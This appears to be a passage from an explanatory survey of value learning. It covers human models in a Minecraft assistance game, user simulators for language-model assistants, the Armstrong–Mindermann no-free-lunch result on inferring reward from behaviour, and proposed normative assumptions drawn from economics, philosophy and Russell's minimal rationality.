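They built eight human models. Two were programs that learned to build as efficiently as possible, one of them with some randomness to approximate Boltzmann rationality. Three were neural networks that learned to imitate the recorded players, using sessions in which people played alone, sessions with a helper, or both. The last three combined each of these networks with a search for actions that would earn more reward, a method called piKL. The table compares four of the eight models with real players. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicted the actions of people playing alone, so lower is better.

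| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder with randomness | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Efficient builder with search | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation of all sessions | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation of all sessions, with search | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 25% | 95% |

The efficient builders worked far faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The pure imitator predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated over a session, so it built too slowly. Adding search made its predictions slightly worse but brought its building speed much closer to people's. The designers had to choose how strongly search should override imitation. A weaker search would have predicted actions slightly better, with a cross-entropy of 1.91 instead of 1.98, but they preferred the setting that matched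 people's speed.

They also tested the assistant trained with each human model on all the other models, to check that it had not just adapted to the quirks of one. The assistants trained with efficient builders did worst, and those trained with imitation and search did best overall. A player simulated with the chosen model finished 90 per cent of the house alone, using 245 block placements and removals. When the assistant helped, the player needed 179 to reach 93 per cent, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house.

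Sixteen people then took part in the main study. Each built one unfamiliar house five times. The first time was for practice. In the other four, which came in random order, they built it alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained only to imitate human helpers, and with an expert human. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave this assistant 3.1 on average, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They were impressed by how this assistant learned from corrections. If someone removed one or two wrong blocks, for instance, it would remove others like them.

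Eighteen recorded sessions were enough to train an assistant that helped new people build new houses. This is the best evidence so far that a learned human model can work in an assistance game of realistic size. The result depends on knowing the players' goals during training and, to a lesser extent, on their rationality, since the search assumes that they want to finish the house. Every player in the final study could also see a blueprint.

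### From houses to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the same method to language models. A designer would collect descriptions of tasks, and a language model would play a person who wants help with one of them. The assistant would see the conversation but not the description.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the simulated person matters in training of this kind. They trained copies of a small language model, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to act like a person. Another was the same model after further training on what real people had written to chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, people preferred the assistant trained with the model told to act like a person to the untrained original 51 per cent of the time,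 which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the model that had learned from real users' messages to the original 58 per cent of the time.

The researchers attribute the difference to the role-player's unrealistic behaviour. Role-playing models tend to be predictable and cooperative, while real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. On a benchmark built from real conversations, using a larger imitator produced a better assistant, but using a larger role-player did not. The choice of simulated user mattered most for open-ended work such as creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or programming.

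These chatbot users had no blueprint, so Suh and colleagues did not know their goals and had a language model summarise what each user wanted from the conversation. Both the simulated users and the language models that scored the assistants used these summaries. The method therefore relies on the summarising model to infer goals from behaviour, which is the problem that a model of the person is supposed to solve. If someone asks for help making an angry email harsher, the summary will probably give a harsher email as the goal, even if the person would be glad the next day not to have sent it. The 58 per cent result is good evidence that the simulated users wrote like real ones, but participants' preferences between assistants cannot show whether the summaries captured what people would want on reflection.

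### Goals that nobody can state

A designer can train a human model on known goals only in tasks where somebody can state the goal, but people mostly need a robot to infer goals that nobody can state. A designer who trains the model on blueprints or paid tasks must therefore assume that people pursue their other goals in the same way. Shah and colleagues make a milder assumption, that people plan alike in similar tasks, but they call even this one strong because people may have special rules of thumb for each kind of task.

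A training task also reveals only the parts of a person's planning that the task requires. Someone who plans three moves ahead appears perfectly rational in every task that lasts three moves. A robot that learned its model of the person's planning from such tasks could see them save nothing for retirement and conclude that they do not care about being poor in old age. Longer tasks with known goals would expose the person's short-sightedness, but the designer would have to suspect it already to know to include them.

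Experiments on people suggest that models of choice carry over only partly to new settings. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a language model that uses a person's behaviour in one psychological experiment to predict their choices in another. This improved predictions less when the model had not been trained on the second kind of experiment. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an attempt to change people instead of the model, in which researchers taught participants to compare pieces of behaviour by their regret, then explained the rewards in a new setting and asked for comparisons there. The training did not seem to carry over, perhaps because participants were tired from learning both the rule and the new setting.

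A designer can test whether a human model transfers by training it on some tasks with known goals and using it to infer the goals in others. Success across many different tasks would be a reason for confidence. But the designer can't run this test for a goal that nobody can state, because there is no right answer to compare with the robot's. The designer could still check how well the model predicts what people do when they pursue such a goal, but a model can predict behaviour well without inferring rewards well. The network that Shah and colleagues trained without an optimal start predicted behaviour well but inferred almost nothing about rewards.

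People may also act differently in tasks with known goals than in other tasks, because somebody else has usually set the goal, the task is short, and the goal stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier methods for learning people's mistakes, including the one Reddy and colleagues tested on Lunar Lander, assume that a person's policy does not change over time. That assumption is more plausible for someone following instructions than for someone working out what they want.

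The Minecraft players had a blueprint, so they normally removed a block because it was in the wrong place. People designing their own house also remove blocks because they have changed their minds. The participants who designed the houses may well have done this, but Laidlaw and colleagues used only the finished buildings, so their human model never learned from it. If someone took down part of a wall to see how the room would look without it, an assistant with this model could take that as a correction and demolish the rest.

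## Where the missing assumptions could come from

A designer who cannot learn from data how people pursue their unstated goals has to get that part of the human model from somewhere else. Possible sources include people's opinions about mistakes, what they say they want, how their minds work, and the rules economists use to judge welfare.

### What makes an assumption normative

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumptions normative. A normative assumption favours one planner-reward pair over another that produces the same policy, so no observation of behaviour can support or undermine it. "People usually do what serves their goals" is one, because it favours the competent coffee lover over the incompetent coffee hater. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong describes two equivalent ways to build one into a robot. The designer can give the favoured pair a higher prior probability,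 or add a rule that raises its probability whenever the robot sees certain behaviour.

The name comes from a comparison with Hume's argument about "is" and "ought". Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's behaviour as the "is", the person's reward function as the "ought", and the assumption about the planner as the extra premise that connects them.

The comparison with Hume's argument is imperfect. Whether Alice the poker player wants money seems to be a fact about her, even if nobody can work it out from how she plays. If so, the gap is between her behaviour and her mind, and evidence other than her play might close it. Hume's argument fits better when someone must decide which of a person's conflicting choices was a mistake, because calling a choice a mistake means the person should have chosen differently.

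Armstrong goes further and regards a normative assumption as part of the definition of a person's reward function, since observation cannot confirm the assumption. The only question is then whether people would accept the definition. One reader objected that this assumes there are no independent facts about values. The designer has to supply a normative assumption either way, but it could be false if such facts exist.

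### People's judgements of mistakes

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to people as well as machines, yet people routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and that these go beyond a preference for simplicity. A reader of Rohin Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) suggested that people understand others by using their own, similar brains to simulate them, which would explain why people find it harder to infer the goals of someone whose brain works unusually.

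A robot could learn to predict these judgements from examples, and the designer could test the predictions in the ordinary way. Treating the judgements as correct, however, is a normative choice. Agreement shows only that people share assumptions, and they do not agree about everything. Americans and Indians, for example, explained the same acts differently. People also fail to see some of their own biases, so the designer would have to decide whose judgement counts when someone denies having made a mistake.

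Even in the clearest cases, judging whether behaviour is rational depends on a view about what should matter. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong compares three influences on what a buyer will pay for a product: a random number the buyer has just heard, an insult or compliment from the seller, and the same insult or compliment when the exchange is broadcast to the world. Armstrong calls the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, and places the private insult somewhere in between. The pattern of behaviour is the same in all three, so the difference is in which influences people consider relevant. A reader added that a sequence of trades that leaves someone poorer, a standard demonstration of irrationality, would be perfectly sensible for a person who enjoyed making the trades.

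Another approach is to let people set the standard for their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid participants to report which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the standard rules and revised their choices to fit. This is good evidence that people regard some of their own choices as mistakes. But such rules mostly require choices to be consistent with each other. Someone who reliably picked the worst lottery would satisfy them as well as someone who reliably picked the best, so the rules cannot exclude a reversed planner.

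### What people say they want

A robot can ask people instead of watching them, but it needs a model of speech to learn anything from their answers. In Armstrong's example, a person has an even chance of being given a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone.

Suppose the person gains α from having the sword rather than the iPhone. They also gain β from saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", plus γ if they have the sword or δ if they have the iPhone. If they are rational, what they say implies that β + γ is at least zero and β + δ is at most zero. If they always choose the worst option, both inequalities reverse. Neither inequality contains α, because the person did not choose the present, so without an assumption about speech the robot has learned only what the person likes to say.

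The assumption that people express regret truthfully makes α positive or zero, so the robot can conclude that the person does not prefer the iPhone. This does not rule out the planner that always chooses the worst option, because the person may want the sword, want to lie about it, and be very bad at lying.

If the person can also affect which present they get, and tries to get the sword, a planner that always chooses the worst option no longer fits. A planner that is rational about presents but chooses the worst option when speaking still fits, but it is more complicated. A preference for simplicity could not distinguish the sensible explanation from its reverse on its own, but it helps now that the designer has added an assumption.

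However, the assumption about regret is often false. People tell a beloved relative that they like a present when they don't, and some people regret every choice they make. A designer could ask people which of their statements are sincere, but their answers might also be insincere. Having one group label another group's lies would only make the robot depend on the labellers' honesty and biases.

People's statements need interpretation even when they are sincere. Stuart Russell, discussing his book on the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* podcast, gave the example of a computer user who asks for more disk space. Deleting every file would free the space, but a sensible assistant offers to empty the trash, because the user has a larger plan that needs the other files. Russell treats a request as evidence about what someone wants rather than as a complete statement of it.

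Shah suggests assuming that people's words and actions should mostly agree, with rules for when they don't. Krasheninnikov and colleagues later proposed one such rule, a method for handling conflicting reward functions, but it also depends on the designer's assumptions about error.

### The internal structure of the mind

The theorem concerns what a person does, so information about how the person decides might resolve some of the ambiguity. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each of Alice's two possible motives in the poker hand.

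| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| What she uses to estimate her chance of winning | Her cards and the cards on the table | Bob's behaviour |
| When she calls | The chance is above 0.5 | The chance is below 0.5 |

Her cards are strong and Bob seems confident, so both programs call, but someone who could read the program would know what Alice wanted.

This works only if the variables in the program represent what their names suggest. Suppose the number that Alice computes from Bob's behaviour is her chance of losing, not her chance of winning. If her program calls when this number is below 0.5, she wants to win. Relabelling the number therefore reverses the goal we infer, even though the calculation is the same. With a human brain, somebody would have to find the relevant quantities and then establish what they represent.

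Armstrong has proposed doing this by looking for preferences in people's mental models, the imagined situations they use when thinking about what to do. For example, someone may picture being rich and being poor, all else equal, and judge being rich to be better. Researchers would identify what each part of the model represents by checking how well it tracks things in the world. They would then weigh many such comparisons against each other and combine them into one utility function.

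Two people who behave identically could have different mental models, so this method uses information that the theorem leaves out. As Armstrong acknowledges, it still requires a normative assumption, because facts about the brain don't require anyone to count these comparisons as the person's preferences. The comparisons also don't cover unfamiliar situations. For example, someone may want the world to contain more pleasant experiences but have no idea whether an unfamiliar kind of machine has them.

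### When economists count a choice as a mistake

Economists have a practical reason to define mistakes, since they advise governments on which policies make people better off. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to judge what makes people better off without inferring their goals. They describe each decision by the set of available options and an ancillary condition, a circumstance such as which option is the default, that may affect the choice but that an adviser considers irrelevant to welfare. Roughly, option x is better than option y for a person if they never choose y when x is available.

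This rule avoids the problem of a reversed planner because it defines what is better for people by what they choose. An adviser only needs to predict choices and can test those predictions by observation. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under weak assumptions, the resulting comparisons never form a cycle. Any rule that ranks more options must sometimes overrule the person's choices.

The rule gives no answer, however, when choices conflict. The other Alice prefers the vegetarian café when she sets out and the doughnuts when she passes the shop. She sometimes chooses each over the other, so neither is better for her under the rule. One economist might trust the earlier choice because temptation had not yet affected it, and another might trust the later one because people fully appreciate a pleasure only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve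 that controversy".

The economist could avoid the conflict by describing the options as "doughnuts chosen by Alice at the shop door" and "doughnuts chosen by Alice at home", so that she never faces the same decision twice. Bernheim and Rangel reject this because it makes her choices useless to anyone deciding for her. A red car is still red if an adviser picks it, but doughnuts that an adviser picks are not "chosen by Alice". The same reasoning applies to a robot acting on a person's behalf.

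Consistent mistakes create the opposite problem, because the rule counts them as preferences. If someone has mixed up the buttons on the paperclip machine and always makes paperclips when they want staples, the rule ranks paperclips higher. Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to leave out choices made by people who were confused or manipulated, but the economist has to say what counts as confusion. Beshears and colleagues, in *How are preferences revealed*, list five warning signs that a choice may not reflect a person's interests: the person chose passively, the decision was complex, they had little experience of it, someone was marketing to them, or the costs and benefits came at different times. A designer could use such a list to give some choices less weight, although many of life's most important decisions would show several of these signs.

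In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) keep the idea of an underlying goal and describe mistakes as actions people would not take if they could fully assess the consequences. In an earlier paper (2007), they argued that, with suitable extra assumptions, choices can reveal both what people want and how they fail to get it.

Suppose a fair coin has just landed tails three times, and someone prefers a bet that pays $9 on heads to one that pays $10 on tails. If they care only about money, they have made a mistake that costs them 50 cents on average, probably because they think heads is due. But the choice isn't a mistake if they enjoy betting on heads, so to call it one we have to assume that people don't care how a coin lands. That assumption is easy to accept, though few choices outside gambling allow one as safe. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*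 acknowledges the fear that mistakes could become a free parameter that economists adjust to explain any behaviour.

Other economists would measure well-being directly, for instance by asking people how they feel. Bernheim thinks this approach has serious conceptual difficulties. For a robot, it would also bring back the problem of interpreting what people say.

### The principle of charity

Philosophers met the same problem when they asked how anyone could come to understand a complete stranger. Donald Davidson (1973) and David Lewis (1974) each discussed it in a paper called *Radical Interpretation*. Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet" whenever it is raining. The words may mean that it is raining, in which case he is always right, or that it is dry, in which case he is always wrong. What he says depends on what the words mean and what he believes, just as an action depends on a reward function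 and a planner.

Davidson's answer is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter should choose meanings that make most of the speaker's beliefs true, as far as the interpreter can judge. Lewis extended charity to desires. His interpreter attributes to people the beliefs and desires they ought to have, given their history, and looks for a combination that gives them good reasons for what they do.

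The principle of charity must apply to desires if it is to exclude all of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations. Under the reversed planner a person fails constantly, and under the indifferent planner they have no reason to do anything, so an interpreter who looks for good reasons can reject both. But a person who wants only to do exactly what they do is perfectly rational and need not have any false beliefs. An interpreter can reject this explanation only on the grounds that it is a bizarre thing to want.

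For Davidson and Lewis, charity is part of what it means to interpret someone, which is close to Armstrong's view that normative assumptions help define a reward function. Charity also builds the interpreter's own opinions into the result. Lewis accepted this and asked whose opinions anyone would rather use. For a robot, the designer's idea of a reasonable desire becomes part of the prior. If the designer cannot imagine wanting to live alone, the robot may infer that a contented hermit wants friends but is too shy to make them, and invite visitors. Charity also doesn't settle what Alice wants in the poker example, since wanting money and wanting Bob are both ordinary desires.

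### Whether the theorem blocks ambitious value learning

Ambitious value learning is Shah's term for trying to infer, from human behaviour, a utility function that would be safe for an AI system to maximise. *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes the researcher has unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person with false memories in any simulated situation. The theorem shows that even this much data is not enough to infer the utility function without further assumptions.

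Paul Christiano argues against ambitious value learning in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, without relying on the theorem. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a robot imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better, the robot needs to know which parts of the behaviour to discard, and that information comes entirely from the model of the person's mistakes. Christiano therefore calls this model "the main affair". He doubts it would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour, and he suspects cognitive science may eventually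 show that what a person really wants was not well defined.

The robot's uncertainty about θ, though central to assistance games, does not remove the need for good assumptions. Shah points out that once the robot has learned everything it can, it averages the reward functions it still considers possible and maximises that average. It is then optimising a single function, and the quality of that function depends on the assumptions that produced it.

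The theorem rules out learning without assumptions, but nobody has shown that the assumptions must be as complicated as Christiano fears. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few minimal assumptions would let a robot learn the rest from data. Shah adds that the inferred function may only need to be good enough, not the person's true utility function, if one exists. This hope is reasonable, but Skalse and Abate's results show that a small error in the human model can have large effects when the robot has many rewards to learn.

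### Whether modest assumptions are enough

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell treats human behaviour as the ultimate source of a machine's information about human preferences. On the podcast, he agreed that people are not perfectly rational but denied that this makes it impossible to recover their preferences from behaviour.

His example is Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. It is logically possible that Kasparov wanted to lose every game, that his planning was so perverse that he kept playing excellent moves, and that he looked delighted when he won because his attempts to show his feelings were reversed too. (Russell attributes this idea to Davidson under the name radical interpretation, though Davidson used that name for the whole task of interpreting a stranger.)

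Russell objects that such an explanation takes away the meaning of the word "preference". If a player resigned every time they could checkmate in one move, it would make no sense to say that they wanted to win. He therefore proposes assuming minimal rationality, which means that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Someone who keeps taking a $1,000 bill instead of a lump of coal prefers the money. The robot can learn what people want from such cases and use that knowledge to interpret harder decisions. Lee Sedol made losing moves against the Go program AlphaGo, but he would surely have accepted a win if offered one, so the robot should conclude that he could not find the winning moves.

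Minimal rationality is itself a normative assumption, so Russell's proposal is consistent with the theorem. He said that he and Armstrong probably differ only in emphasis. Russell adds a reason to think that a weak assumption can support useful inferences about preferences. The paperclip robot, for instance, could ask the person to choose between ninety paperclips and fifty of each. For someone with θ = 0.9, the options are worth 81 and 50 points, so the choice is obvious. For someone with θ = 0.56, they are worth 50.4 and 50 points, so the choice is harder, but a mistake would lose only 0.4 points.

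Some studies also infer goals successfully from ordinary assumptions about how people plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planning a little, acting, and then planning again. If a robot's model assumes perfect planning, it is hard to explain why someone would walk up to a locked door before going back for the key. This model can explain it, because the person may not have planned far enough ahead to see that they needed the key. The method can also infer a goal that the person fails to reach.

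The assumption of minimal rationality is least reliable when a choice is simple and people still regret it. Passing a doughnut shop requires no calculation, so a robot that made this assumption would conclude that Alice wanted the doughnuts. Russell lists weakness of will, short-sightedness and loss of temper among the ways people depart from rationality, and each can affect even the easiest decisions. He also says that people consider only a few options at a time, because they are in the middle of activities they have already committed to. A robot therefore has to know which options a person was considering before it can tell which choice was obvious to them.

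Other decisions have no obvious version to learn from. Christiano accepts that simple models of error can work in narrow areas such as driving from one place to another, but thinks they probably would not work for designing a city or running a company. A person who can easily say whether they prefer a park or a car park at the end of their street would find it hard to choose between two city plans whose effects will take fifty years to appear, and a wrong choice could lose far more than 0.4 points.

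### Whether an assistant needs a full reward function

An assistant that books a train or tidies a room needs a rough idea of the task and a way to find out when it has gone wrong, but not knowledge of everything its user values. If the user makes the final decision, as De Peuter and Kaski's simulated travellers did, they can ignore advice based on a poor inference.

A robot can also limit the harm from a poor inference by not fully maximising the reward function it inferred. Shah mentions quantilizers, systems that pick at random from the top few per cent of a set of possible actions. Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible actions, and its inferred reward function wrongly ranks a disastrous one first. Maximising this function would lead the robot to choose that action, but picking at random from the top 10 per cent would reduce the chance to one in a hundred. The designer still has to supply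 the initial set of actions and decide what percentage the robot picks from.

Some researchers doubt that a reward function is the right target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences do not capture the full meaning of human values, and that a single utility function ignores the possibility that some values cannot be measured against each other. Shah, in the comments on *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, leans towards thinking that a system should not explicitly maximise expected utility. He cites CIRL as a step away from that design, since the person and the robot optimise a reward together and the robot need not contain an explicit copy of it.

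This approach reduces the assumptions but does not remove them. A robot that accepts corrections must assume that a correction means it did something wrong, and one that follows instructions must decide how literally to take them. Shah also warns that if safe assistants do no better than people, companies will have an economic incentive to use unsafe systems that outperform people. Armstrong worries that more capable systems will put people in situations they have never faced, where their judgement is a poor safeguard.

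An assistant could try to leave people free to work out their own values. A reader of Shah's post pointed out that the assistant would then have to protect them from manipulation by other AI systems without blocking honest discussion. If an assistant tells a patient about a new treatment and the patient changes their mind, somebody must judge whether the assistant informed or manipulated the patient, and they cannot tell from the patient's choice alone.
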